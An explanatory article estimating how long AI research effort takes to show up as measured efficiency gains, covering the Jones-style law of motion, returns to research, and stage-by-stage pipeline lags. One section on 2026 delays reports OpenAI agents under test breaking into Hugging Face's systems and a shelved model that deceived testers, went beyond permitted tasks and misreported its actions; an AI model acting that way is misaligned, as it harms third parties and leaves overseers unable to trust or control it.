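# Time lags between AI research effort and measured efficiency gains

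## What is being estimated, and where time enters

AI models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of the same computing power, through better model designs, training data and training procedures. Economists treat the second kind of progress much like any other production process, with people and equipment as inputs and better methods as the output. The practical question is how much more efficient AI becomes, and when, if the amount of AI research doubles.

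Most of the attention has gone to how much research raises efficiency, rather than when, because the size of the effect bears on whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration. By default, most estimates compare the gains in a period with the research in the same period. But people can measure a gain only after someone has tested an idea, built it into a training run and finished the model. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research therefore involves a choice about which dates to compare, and people often make it without noticing.

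### Efficiency, effort and growth rates

*Algorithmic efficiency*, written A, is the inverse of the training compute (the total amount of calculation) that a model needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If half the compute suffices, A has doubled. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a round figure: models of 2025 might need about a third of the compute that models of 2024 needed for the same performance, so A triples in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of matching the text-prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

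Gains compound, so the growth rates below are the natural logarithm of the total gain divided by the number of years. For a 700-fold gain over seven years, the logarithm is about 6.55 and the growth rate is 0.94 a year, which is a factor of roughly 2.5 each year, not 100. On the same scale, doubling every year is a growth rate of about 0.7, tripling is 1.1 and a tenfold rise is 2.3.

Nobody observes A directly. Researchers either fix a benchmark score and track how much compute it takes to reach it, or fit a model of performance and attribute to better methods any improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of a threefold gain a year for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on general text) and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole training process. According to *The least understood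 driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could move some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. Much of the gain may come from better data, or from a handful of innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. In the latter case, A depends on the size of the training run, so it is not really a single number.

*Research effort*, written I, is hard to measure because it has to combine inputs as different as a researcher's week and a month on a cluster of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as a function of research compute and cognitive labour in which doubling both inputs doubles the effort. Cunningham and colleagues add a third input, the compute used to run AI systems while they do research, and weight the growth of each input by its share of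 research spending. These shares serve as estimates of each input's *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in that input while the others stay fixed. The estimates hold if labs spend their money well, because they will then spend most on the inputs with the highest elasticity.

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022 illustrate the calculation. The company's compute spending grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.3 a year, and its staff at 0.85. With a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on staff, effort grew at about 1.15 a year, which means it slightly more than tripled annually. Where such figures are missing, researchers count papers or their authors instead.

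### The law of motion

The equation that links the two quantities goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency at a given moment. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the general pace, and the exponent λ (lambda) determines how strongly growth responds to current effort. Doubling the effort immediately doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1 and treat a value below 1 as a penalty for working in parallel, because teams may try the same idea or have to wait for one another.

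The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given amount of effort yields. With β at 0, past progress makes no difference, and a negative β would mean that discoveries make later ones easier to find. (Some papers put the change in A on the left side instead of its growth rate, and write the exponent on A as φ, which equals 1 − β.)

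How fast does A grow in the long run, if effort keeps growing? Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating over time gives

rate of change of ln(growth of A) = λ × (growth of I) − β × (growth of A)

Under *balanced growth*, where effort and efficiency each grow at a constant rate, the left side is zero. The two terms on the right must then cancel, and it follows that

r = λ / β = (growth of A) / (growth of I)

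The quantity r, the *returns to research effort*, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each one per cent increase in effort. Doubling effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives the *growth-ratio estimate* of r, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method. It is attractive because it needs only two numbers, but it cannot separate λ from β, since λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 fit a balanced growth path equally well.

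Cunningham and colleagues work through a simple case in which efficiency triples each year, in line with the estimate for pretraining. Staff at the leading labs and compute for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so effort tripled whatever weight each gets. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

That result is sensitive to the inputs. Replacing the threefold estimate of efficiency growth with the tenfold one, while keeping effort the same, gives an r of about 2.1. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, with efficiency growing at 1.1 a year and effort at 1.15, give an r just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out growth in the compute used by AI systems that do research, because they think its share of spending is probably still low. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

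### Why the value 1 matters

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. A system that is twice as efficient then supplies twice as much research labour from the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes this as I = c × A, where c is the stock of compute. Substituting it into the law of motion gives

growth of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

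Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, every doubling of A makes efficiency grow 41 per cent faster. Taken literally, the equation then implies that A reaches infinity in finite time. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, A still rises, but its growth rate falls. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three cases and adds that the acceleration lasts only as long as r stays above 1.

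The argument holds only if nothing else limits research, which is a demanding condition. AI researchers need compute for experiments, and better software may not replace it. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and does not grow. The comparison with 1 then uses a third of r, which is below 1 for all their own estimates.

Whether the relation I = c × A holds also depends on which kind of efficiency A measures. It is exact if A is efficiency in *running* AI systems, because more efficient systems can be run in greater numbers. If A is efficiency in *training*, the relation holds only if a model's research value rises in proportion to its training compute, and nobody has shown that it does. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors: r itself, how strongly research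 effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly capability responds to higher efficiency. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three exceeds 1. In Epoch AI's scenario the second and third factors multiply to exactly 1, so the outcome depends only on r.

### The estimates of 2024

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four fields of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. Only the first two are AI research in the usual sense. Computer vision is the recognition of images. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and efficiency here means how few trials the system needs. SAT solvers determine whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem whose goal and constraints are all linear. The paper measures effort by counting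 the distinct authors who published on each subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Growth-ratio estimate of r | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
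| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

In the table, r has little to do with how fast a field advances. Efficiency in linear programming grew about one-eighth as fast as in computer vision, but the two growth ratios are nearly the same. The number of authors in linear programming was also hardly growing (about 0.07 a year, judging by the ratio, against 0.64 in computer vision).

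All four medians exceed 1, but three of the four intervals include 1. The exception is SAT solvers, whose efficiency figure is the least reliable of the four. Erdil and colleagues inferred that efficiency doubled every two years by combining the classical two-year doubling of hardware with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The intervals are wide because each field had only one data point, its average growth rate over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues therefore started from a deliberately vague assumption, with 90 per cent of the probability on values of r between 0.03 and 37.5, and used the one observation to narrow it. So little data cannot show whether the equation fits, and they call their conclusions tentative. They had enough observations to fit the equation to a full series only for a chess engine and for US productivity.

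Counting authors can also make the estimate of r too high or too low. The count leaves out the compute used for experiments. If that compute grew faster than the number of authors, true effort grew faster than the count, and the true r is lower than the value in the table. A narrow count misses ideas from neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, a design feature of today's language models that owes much to computer vision. They suspect that the wider pool of research grew more slowly than the narrow one, which would make the true r higher.

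Later work has changed these central estimates little. Chan and colleagues cite central values from Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adjusts the historical evidence to account for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter, and gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. It estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would keep accelerating after an initial speed-up.

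### Same-period effort and two kinds of delay

All of this leaves out when the effort took place. Integrating the law of motion between two dates, t₁ and t₂, gives the form that Erdil and colleagues use for estimation:

[A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β] / β = θ × ∫ I(t)^λ dt, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂

The estimate relates efficiency gains to research effort over the same period. The gain in efficiency between January 2020 and January 2021 is compared with the effort of those twelve months, and work from 2019 counts only through the level of efficiency already reached by January 2020. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe λ as the returns to "contemporaneous research effort".

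This simplification is tolerable for the whole economy, where inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In AI, effort may triple in a year, which would make effort two years ago a ninth of today's. Even then, ignoring the lag would not change the growth ratio if effort had always grown at a constant rate, because effort two years earlier would have grown just as fast and θ would absorb the difference in level. The lag affects the ratio when the growth rate of effort changes.

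The *pipeline lag*, L, is the time from the research effort to the date its gain enters the efficiency data. The simplest way to allow for it is to replace I(t) in the law of motion with I(t − L). With a lag of one year, for example, a gain that appears in 2026 is attributed to research effort in 2025. The equation does not determine L, which depends on laboratories, training schedules and benchmarks.

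A second delay exists even if L is zero. If the growth of effort steps up from 0.7 a year to 1.1, the growth of efficiency rises gradually and levels off only when β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of I. Erdil and colleagues call this "convergence to equilibrium"; *gradual response* is a plainer name. In a chart, both delays appear as efficiency trailing effort, but they call for different treatment. Shifting the effort series by L corrects for the pipeline lag. The gradual response is already part of the law of motion, so fitting the full equation and also lengthening L to allow for it counts the same delay twice.

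## How long each stage takes, from idea to benchmark score

The pipeline lag is the sum of several shorter delays. A researcher has an idea, tries it in small experiments and then tests it at larger scale. If it still works, the laboratory adds it to its *training recipe*, the set of methods, data and settings for its next big model. The laboratory then carries out the main training run, post-training (further training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant) and safety tests before releasing the model. Finally, somebody runs the model on a benchmark and the score enters a dataset.

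A laboratory can use its own result in its next model before publishing it, and it may never publish. Other laboratories usually have to wait for the paper or find the same result themselves. The lag therefore depends on the laboratory, and for the one that had the idea it can be much shorter than the published record suggests.

### From idea to training recipe

The first experiments take little time because they use little compute. One example is Muon, a new *optimiser*, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal weights during training. Muon first drew attention in October 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. A run there took less than half an hour on eight chips, so a researcher could try many variants in a day. Keller Jordan, who led the work, described the method in a blog post that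 December. There is no record of how long he had been thinking about it before October, and the start of work on an idea is rarely recorded.

Researchers can also use small runs in place of large ones. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) predicted some of the final model's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute. If the main run takes 90 days, a run with a thousandth of the compute takes about two hours on the same chips, or nine days on a hundredth of them. Small runs work for testing methods that behave predictably as models grow, but some gains appear only at large scale.

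Larger tests take months. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. They had to add two corrections before the optimiser worked well at this size, after which it needed about half the compute of the standard method. Their paper appeared eleven weeks after Jordan's post. In July 2025 their company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model also trained with Muon. The company had to fix a further instability at that size.

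The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek also published results as it scaled up its version of *mixture-of-experts* layers, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. In January 2024 it published tests on models of up to 16 billion parameters, plus a preliminary test at 145 billion. A model with 236 billion parameters followed in May and one with 671 billion in December. The first step took about four months and the second about seven and a half. Each step includes training and releasing a complete model, so the tests alone must have taken less time.

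Even after a method passes its tests, a laboratory has to wait for its next big training run to use it, because it can change little about a run already under way. BigScience, an international research collaboration, began training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 11 March 2022. Eighteen days later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The paper's rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter implied about 3.5 trillion tokens for a model of BLOOM's size. BigScience could no longer make the model smaller, so it extended the training from 341 billion tokens to 366 billion, about a tenth of what the rule implied.

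The delay between an idea being ready and a laboratory using it depends on how often the laboratory trains a new base model. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, at intervals of nine and twelve months. If ideas become ready at random times, the average delay is half the interval, or 4.5 to 6 months at Meta's pace. The delay is probably shorter for post-training methods, since a laboratory can post-train the same base model several times.

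### Six dated histories

The table follows six ideas from their first public description into large models, with gaps in calendar months from that description. Wide use is a matter of judgement, and the dates below mark when at least two developers used the idea in their main models.

| Idea | First paper or post | First large model | Wide use | Months to first large model | Months to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
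| Transformer, the network design behind today's language models | June 2017 | GPT-1, June 2018 | BERT, October 2018 | 12 | 16 |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | January 2017 | GShard, June 2020 | Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | 41 | 85 |
| Rotary position embeddings, a way to encode word order | April 2021 | GPT-J, June 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 2 | 12 |
| Compute-optimal scaling, the rule for balancing model size and text | March 2022 | Chinchilla, March 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 0 | 11 |
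| Muon optimiser | December 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 2 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | November 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | −2 | 2 |

Mixture-of-experts layers took by far the longest. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described networks with up to 137 billion parameters, but they used an older design than the Transformer. Four years later, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) blamed the slow uptake on complexity, the overhead of communication between chips and unstable training. A laboratory that wanted the gain first had to build software to spread the experts over many chips. Even Google, where the 2017 work was done, left these layers out of PaLM, its largest language model of 2022.

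The start date is also debatable. The general idea of a mixture of experts goes back to a 1991 paper, and if we count from then, the gap to the first large Transformer that used it is 29 years rather than three and a half.

Rotary embeddings and Muon moved much faster, probably because each replaces one component without changing the rest of the training system. A team can try them in an afternoon and put them in the next run. The Transformer took a year to lead to GPT-1 because *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) was mainly about translation, and other researchers needed time to find that the design worked even better when they first trained it on large amounts of general text. Compute can hardly explain the delay, since the paper's largest model took only three and a half days to train on eight chips.

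For compute-optimal scaling, the gap is zero because the count starts at the paper's publication. Hoffmann and colleagues published the rule together with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that tested it, after training more than 400 smaller models. L should start from that earlier research effort. The eleven months from the paper to LLaMA are more informative, because that is about how long another laboratory needs to read a result, plan a new run, carry it out and publish.

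Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to reason, but it did not publish the details, so placing o1 in this row is an inference. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already used checkable rewards, training a code-writing model with the results of software tests. If the count starts with their paper, the gap to o1-preview is 26 months instead of minus two.

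So the same history can give a lag of more than two years or a negative lag, depending on which paper counts as the first. The histories are more useful for explaining why delays differ than for measuring them. A change that fits into existing software can reach a large model within a few months, whereas one that needs new infrastructure, or a new view of what the method is for, can take years.

### Late and missing papers

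Publication dates have become a worse guide to when research was done as competition has grown. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers for general use now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind tended to hold back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

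All three accounts rest on the same newspaper report and its mostly anonymous sources, and none includes the number of papers the embargo affected. If DeepMind uses a method in March and publishes it in September because of the embargo, its own lag is unchanged, but a lag counted from the paper will be six months too short and may be negative. A rival that learns of the method only from the paper starts six months later than it otherwise would.

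It is less clear how much secrecy slows the spread of ideas. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That lag is shorter than DeepMind's embargo, but it measures capability, not the spread of ideas. A rival can reach the same score with a different method, with more compute or by training on a stronger model's outputs. The lag does suggest that other developers often catch up without waiting for a paper.

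### The main training run

The dates of training runs are better documented than those of any earlier stage. BLOOM's training run lasted 117 days. DeepSeek reported that pretraining DeepSeek-V3, its 671-billion-parameter model of December 2024, took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which works out to 54 days.

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate comes from 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it was published. For notable models in general, Epoch AI estimates slower growth, by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. At 1.4 a year, a typical run of three months in 2024 would become one of about six months in 2026. This is an extrapolation, and laboratories now seldom disclose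 the dates needed to test it.

There is also an economic limit on the length of a run. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A longer run performs more calculation, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, a run of length T achieves an effective amount of training proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

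The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate per year of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly gain in hardware per dollar, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and T is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, give or take nearly two years. Under the formula, faster progress makes the best run length shorter.

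The pretraining run adds its full length to the pipeline lag for every pretraining method in the model. If a laboratory settles its recipe in January and trains until June, the finished model uses pretraining methods from January. Post-training methods can be newer because the laboratory applies them after pretraining.

### From the end of training to release

Epoch AI notes that "weeks or months" often pass between the end of training and the public announcement of a model. The few cases with dates cover that whole range. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Some of that time went into further training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had held back the first version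 of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the technology's safety.

The gaps between training and release look shorter for later models. Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the first version that June, two to five months after the training. If he meant the updated version of October 2024, the gap was six to nine months. He dated the training of DeepSeek's model to November and December 2024. DeepSeek released it on 26 December, so the remaining work after training can have taken only a few weeks.

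This stage lasts at least as long as the time between outside testers getting access and the launch, since a nearly finished model must exist before anyone can test it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected access dates from public documents with the help of an AI model and checked only some of them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch. Testers had access to early snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in 2024. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release.

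Many other testing windows were about a week. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, another testing group, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

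These windows show that, before 2026, outside testing rarely accounted for much of the delay. They do not prove that release gaps shrank from seven months to one week, because a laboratory can test a model internally for months before it brings in outsiders, and miclchen includes only models for which somebody disclosed a duration.

### Models held back in 2026

In 2026, laboratories began announcing delays caused by safety concerns. The change followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the incident started a broader shift in how laboratories think about scaling safely. OpenAI delayed work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that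 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment and held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations.

OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but held it back after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, but gave no date (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

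Shelved models make lags harder to measure. The research and training for GPT-6.1 Astra took place, but its gains will not appear in public benchmarks until OpenAI releases the model. It can't be included in an average gap between training and release because it has no release date. Some of its methods may later reach the public in a different model, which would then seem to come from more recent work than it did.

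Anthropic has announced delays at three different points of the pipeline:

- **Pretraining.** Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage, which gives better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the main reasons.
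- **Internal use.** Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.
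- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, without saying how long that would take.

Some press coverage, including Johnson's, describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a finished model, but in Amodei's text they apply to the start of pretraining. A pause before release adds its full length to the age of every idea in the model. Starting pretraining later also makes finished ideas wait, but it leaves time to add newer ones to the recipe. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, so although the model arrives six weeks later, the average age of its ideas may rise by less than that.

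Delays to internal use also lengthen the time before a new model can help with the next round of research. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone in the company uses it. Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety research. Business Today reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help improve future models.

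Outsiders cannot check most of these dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It does find some support in the company's stock market prospectus of October 2026, which mentioned a delay to pretraining of more than a month and in which a false statement would carry legal risk. The post also reports a longer, less noticed delay of about four months. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. If so, the release stage for the strongest models of 2026 is again about as long as it was for the first Claude and GPT-4, after a period when several gaps seem to have been shorter.

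### Entry into a benchmark

The last stage is usually the shortest. Developers publish their own scores on the day of release, and independent groups follow within days or weeks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's capability index in an item dated 16 September 2026, 13 days after the model's launch.

Data from academic studies arrive much later. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures how long the newest models in each study had been out when the study appeared. Across 5,775 records, the mean lag rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the rise is mechanical, because a model family with no new releases ages by a month every month. If researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of model families instead of moving to newer models, the mean would have reached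 almost 33 months.

Academic studies also often test a weaker model than they could have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines about 4,000 papers that tested one model when the developer had a stronger one from the same family available, released within 90 days of the one tested. The median shortfall was 12.6 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An efficiency series based on scores from published studies would therefore include a delay of a year or more that is unrelated to how fast laboratories turn research into models.

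### Ideas that the histories miss

All six ideas in the table succeeded. Histories of this kind leave out ideas that researchers dropped. They also leave out ideas that will succeed but haven't yet, which is a more serious problem for estimating the lag.

Suppose half of all successful ideas reach a large model after one year and the other half after five, so the true average is three years. Someone who studies only ideas from the past three years will find only the fast half and report an average of one year. Similarly, the table cannot yet include slow ideas from 2024, so the difference between Muon's two months and the 41 months for mixture-of-experts layers does not show that adoption has sped up.

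Dropped ideas never produce a gain, so they have no lag to measure. The work spent on them still counts as research effort, so they lower the returns to research.

Counting adoptions more systematically does not remove the difficulty. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) counted how often the largest language models had used known innovations. It credits Google with 14 innovations and 55 adoptions, OpenAI with 5 and 19, and Meta with 3 and 13, or about four adoptions per innovation in each case. But the study warns that the choice of innovations, their origins and the models is somewhat arbitrary, and that some papers do not make clear whether a model used a given innovation. It can also count only innovations that people already know about, while much of the efficiency gain may come from better data and many small adjustments that no paper introduced.

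Secret adoption also distorts the dates. If a laboratory uses a method a year before anyone else documents it, that use is missing from the public record, so the first known use is too late and the lag looks too long. Late papers make the lag look too short, because work on an idea starts well before its first publication. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### A range for each stage

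The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. They apply to a pretraining method at a leading laboratory and start when work on the idea begins, not when it is published.

| Stage | Months | Main evidence | Role of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and small experiments | 1 to 6 | Muon before its first description; weak, since starts have no dates | On the path only if the idea comes from another laboratory |
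| Tests at larger scale | 2 to 6 | Muon in 2025, DeepSeek's expert layers in 2024 | Beside the path |
| Wait for the next recipe | 0 to 6 | Intervals between Llama releases | Beside the path |
| Main training run | 2 to 6 | DeepSeek-V3, BLOOM and the growth in run length | Beside the path |
| Post-training, safety tests and release | 1 to 7 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mythos | Beside the path |
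| Benchmark entry | 0 to 1 | GPT-6 Astra | On the path if the scores come from academic studies |

The low ends add up to 6 months and the high ends to 32, but an idea is unlikely to be fastest or slowest at every stage. If the delays are independent, the combined range narrows to about 13 to 25 months. The stages also overlap, because a laboratory can keep testing a method while it waits for the next run. Muon took only nine months to get from its first public record in the speedrun to the release of Kimi K2. A reasonable estimate of the total for a pretraining method is therefore nine months to two years. An idea from a laboratory that delays its papers can take another six months to reach rivals, and a method that needs new infrastructure can take several years.

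Post-training methods don't need a new pretraining run, which removes much of the wait. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, less than four weeks after the base model it was built on. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm eleven months before R1's release. Three months to a year is a reasonable range for this kind of method, unless a safety review delays the finished model's release.

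## Putting dates on the effort and efficiency data

The ranges above start when work on an idea begins, but almost no dataset contains that date. A staff count shows when people joined a company, a list of papers shows when they came out, and a chart of model capability usually shows when companies released their models. A lag calculated from such data reflects delays in the records as well as the delay in the research.

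Suppose an effort series places a piece of research e months after it took place. Then

apparent lag = L − e

Dating effort too late understates the lag, and dating it too early (a negative e) overstates it. L itself depends on whether efficiency gains are dated from the start of a model's training or from its release, which comes months later.

### The dates in effort data

*Headcount* dates effort too early. A new researcher counts from the first day but may need months to learn the laboratory's code and run useful experiments. If that takes three months, a true lag of 12 months looks like 15. Cunningham and colleagues caution that a company's total staff differs from its research staff. If a laboratory hires salespeople after a successful release, measured effort rises after the efficiency gain it is supposed to explain.

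*Spending* can be recorded early or late, depending on the accounts. A laboratory that buys chips may pay for them months before they run, so the payment date is too early. If the accounts spread the cost over the chips' working life, or if the laboratory rents its computing power, the expense is recorded closer to the time of use. Price changes can also distort spending as a measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of spending, but they know of no ready-made price index that suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling the money spent on a scarce input may not double the amount bought. In a year when laboratories bid up researchers' pay, spending can therefore rise sharply without a matching rise in effort.

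*Experimental compute* can in principle be dated most accurately, because an experiment uses chips while it is running, but laboratories rarely publish it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Outsiders often have to use a company's total stock of chips. That works only if the share used for experiments stays constant, but this share probably falls while a big training run occupies the cluster.

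A count of paper authors includes researchers only when their paper comes out, after most of the work is over. Suppose a team does its research in January 2024 and publishes in September, and the gain appears in the efficiency data in January 2025. The true lag is 12 months, but the lag measured from publication is only four. An embargo that delayed the paper would shorten the measured lag further.

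Annual totals also add some ambiguity. Spending for 2024 is centered on the end of June, while a staff count taken in December describes the company six months later. Pairing them as "2024" data introduces a timing error of half a year.

### The dates in efficiency data

Academic datasets usually date a model by its publication, and industry trackers by its release. Some benchmark tables also give the date of the test, which can be much later. An index that combines several benchmarks adds a further delay, because a model needs scores on enough of them to be included. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale, and included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

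A new model therefore can't be included in such an analysis until it has four benchmark scores, although the chart then places it at its release date. This delay matters little for a study of past trends. But data used to look for a change in the trend this month may lack the newest models, and the estimates for older ones can shift as scores arrive, because the method fits all models and benchmarks together.

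### Efficiency as a remainder

An index of capability is not yet a measure of efficiency, since a better score may come from more compute. Ho and colleagues separate the two with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the capability that compute does not account for. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family at different sizes but with the same methods and data, so differences in score should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b for models at the frontier of capability rose by 0.297 a year, about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

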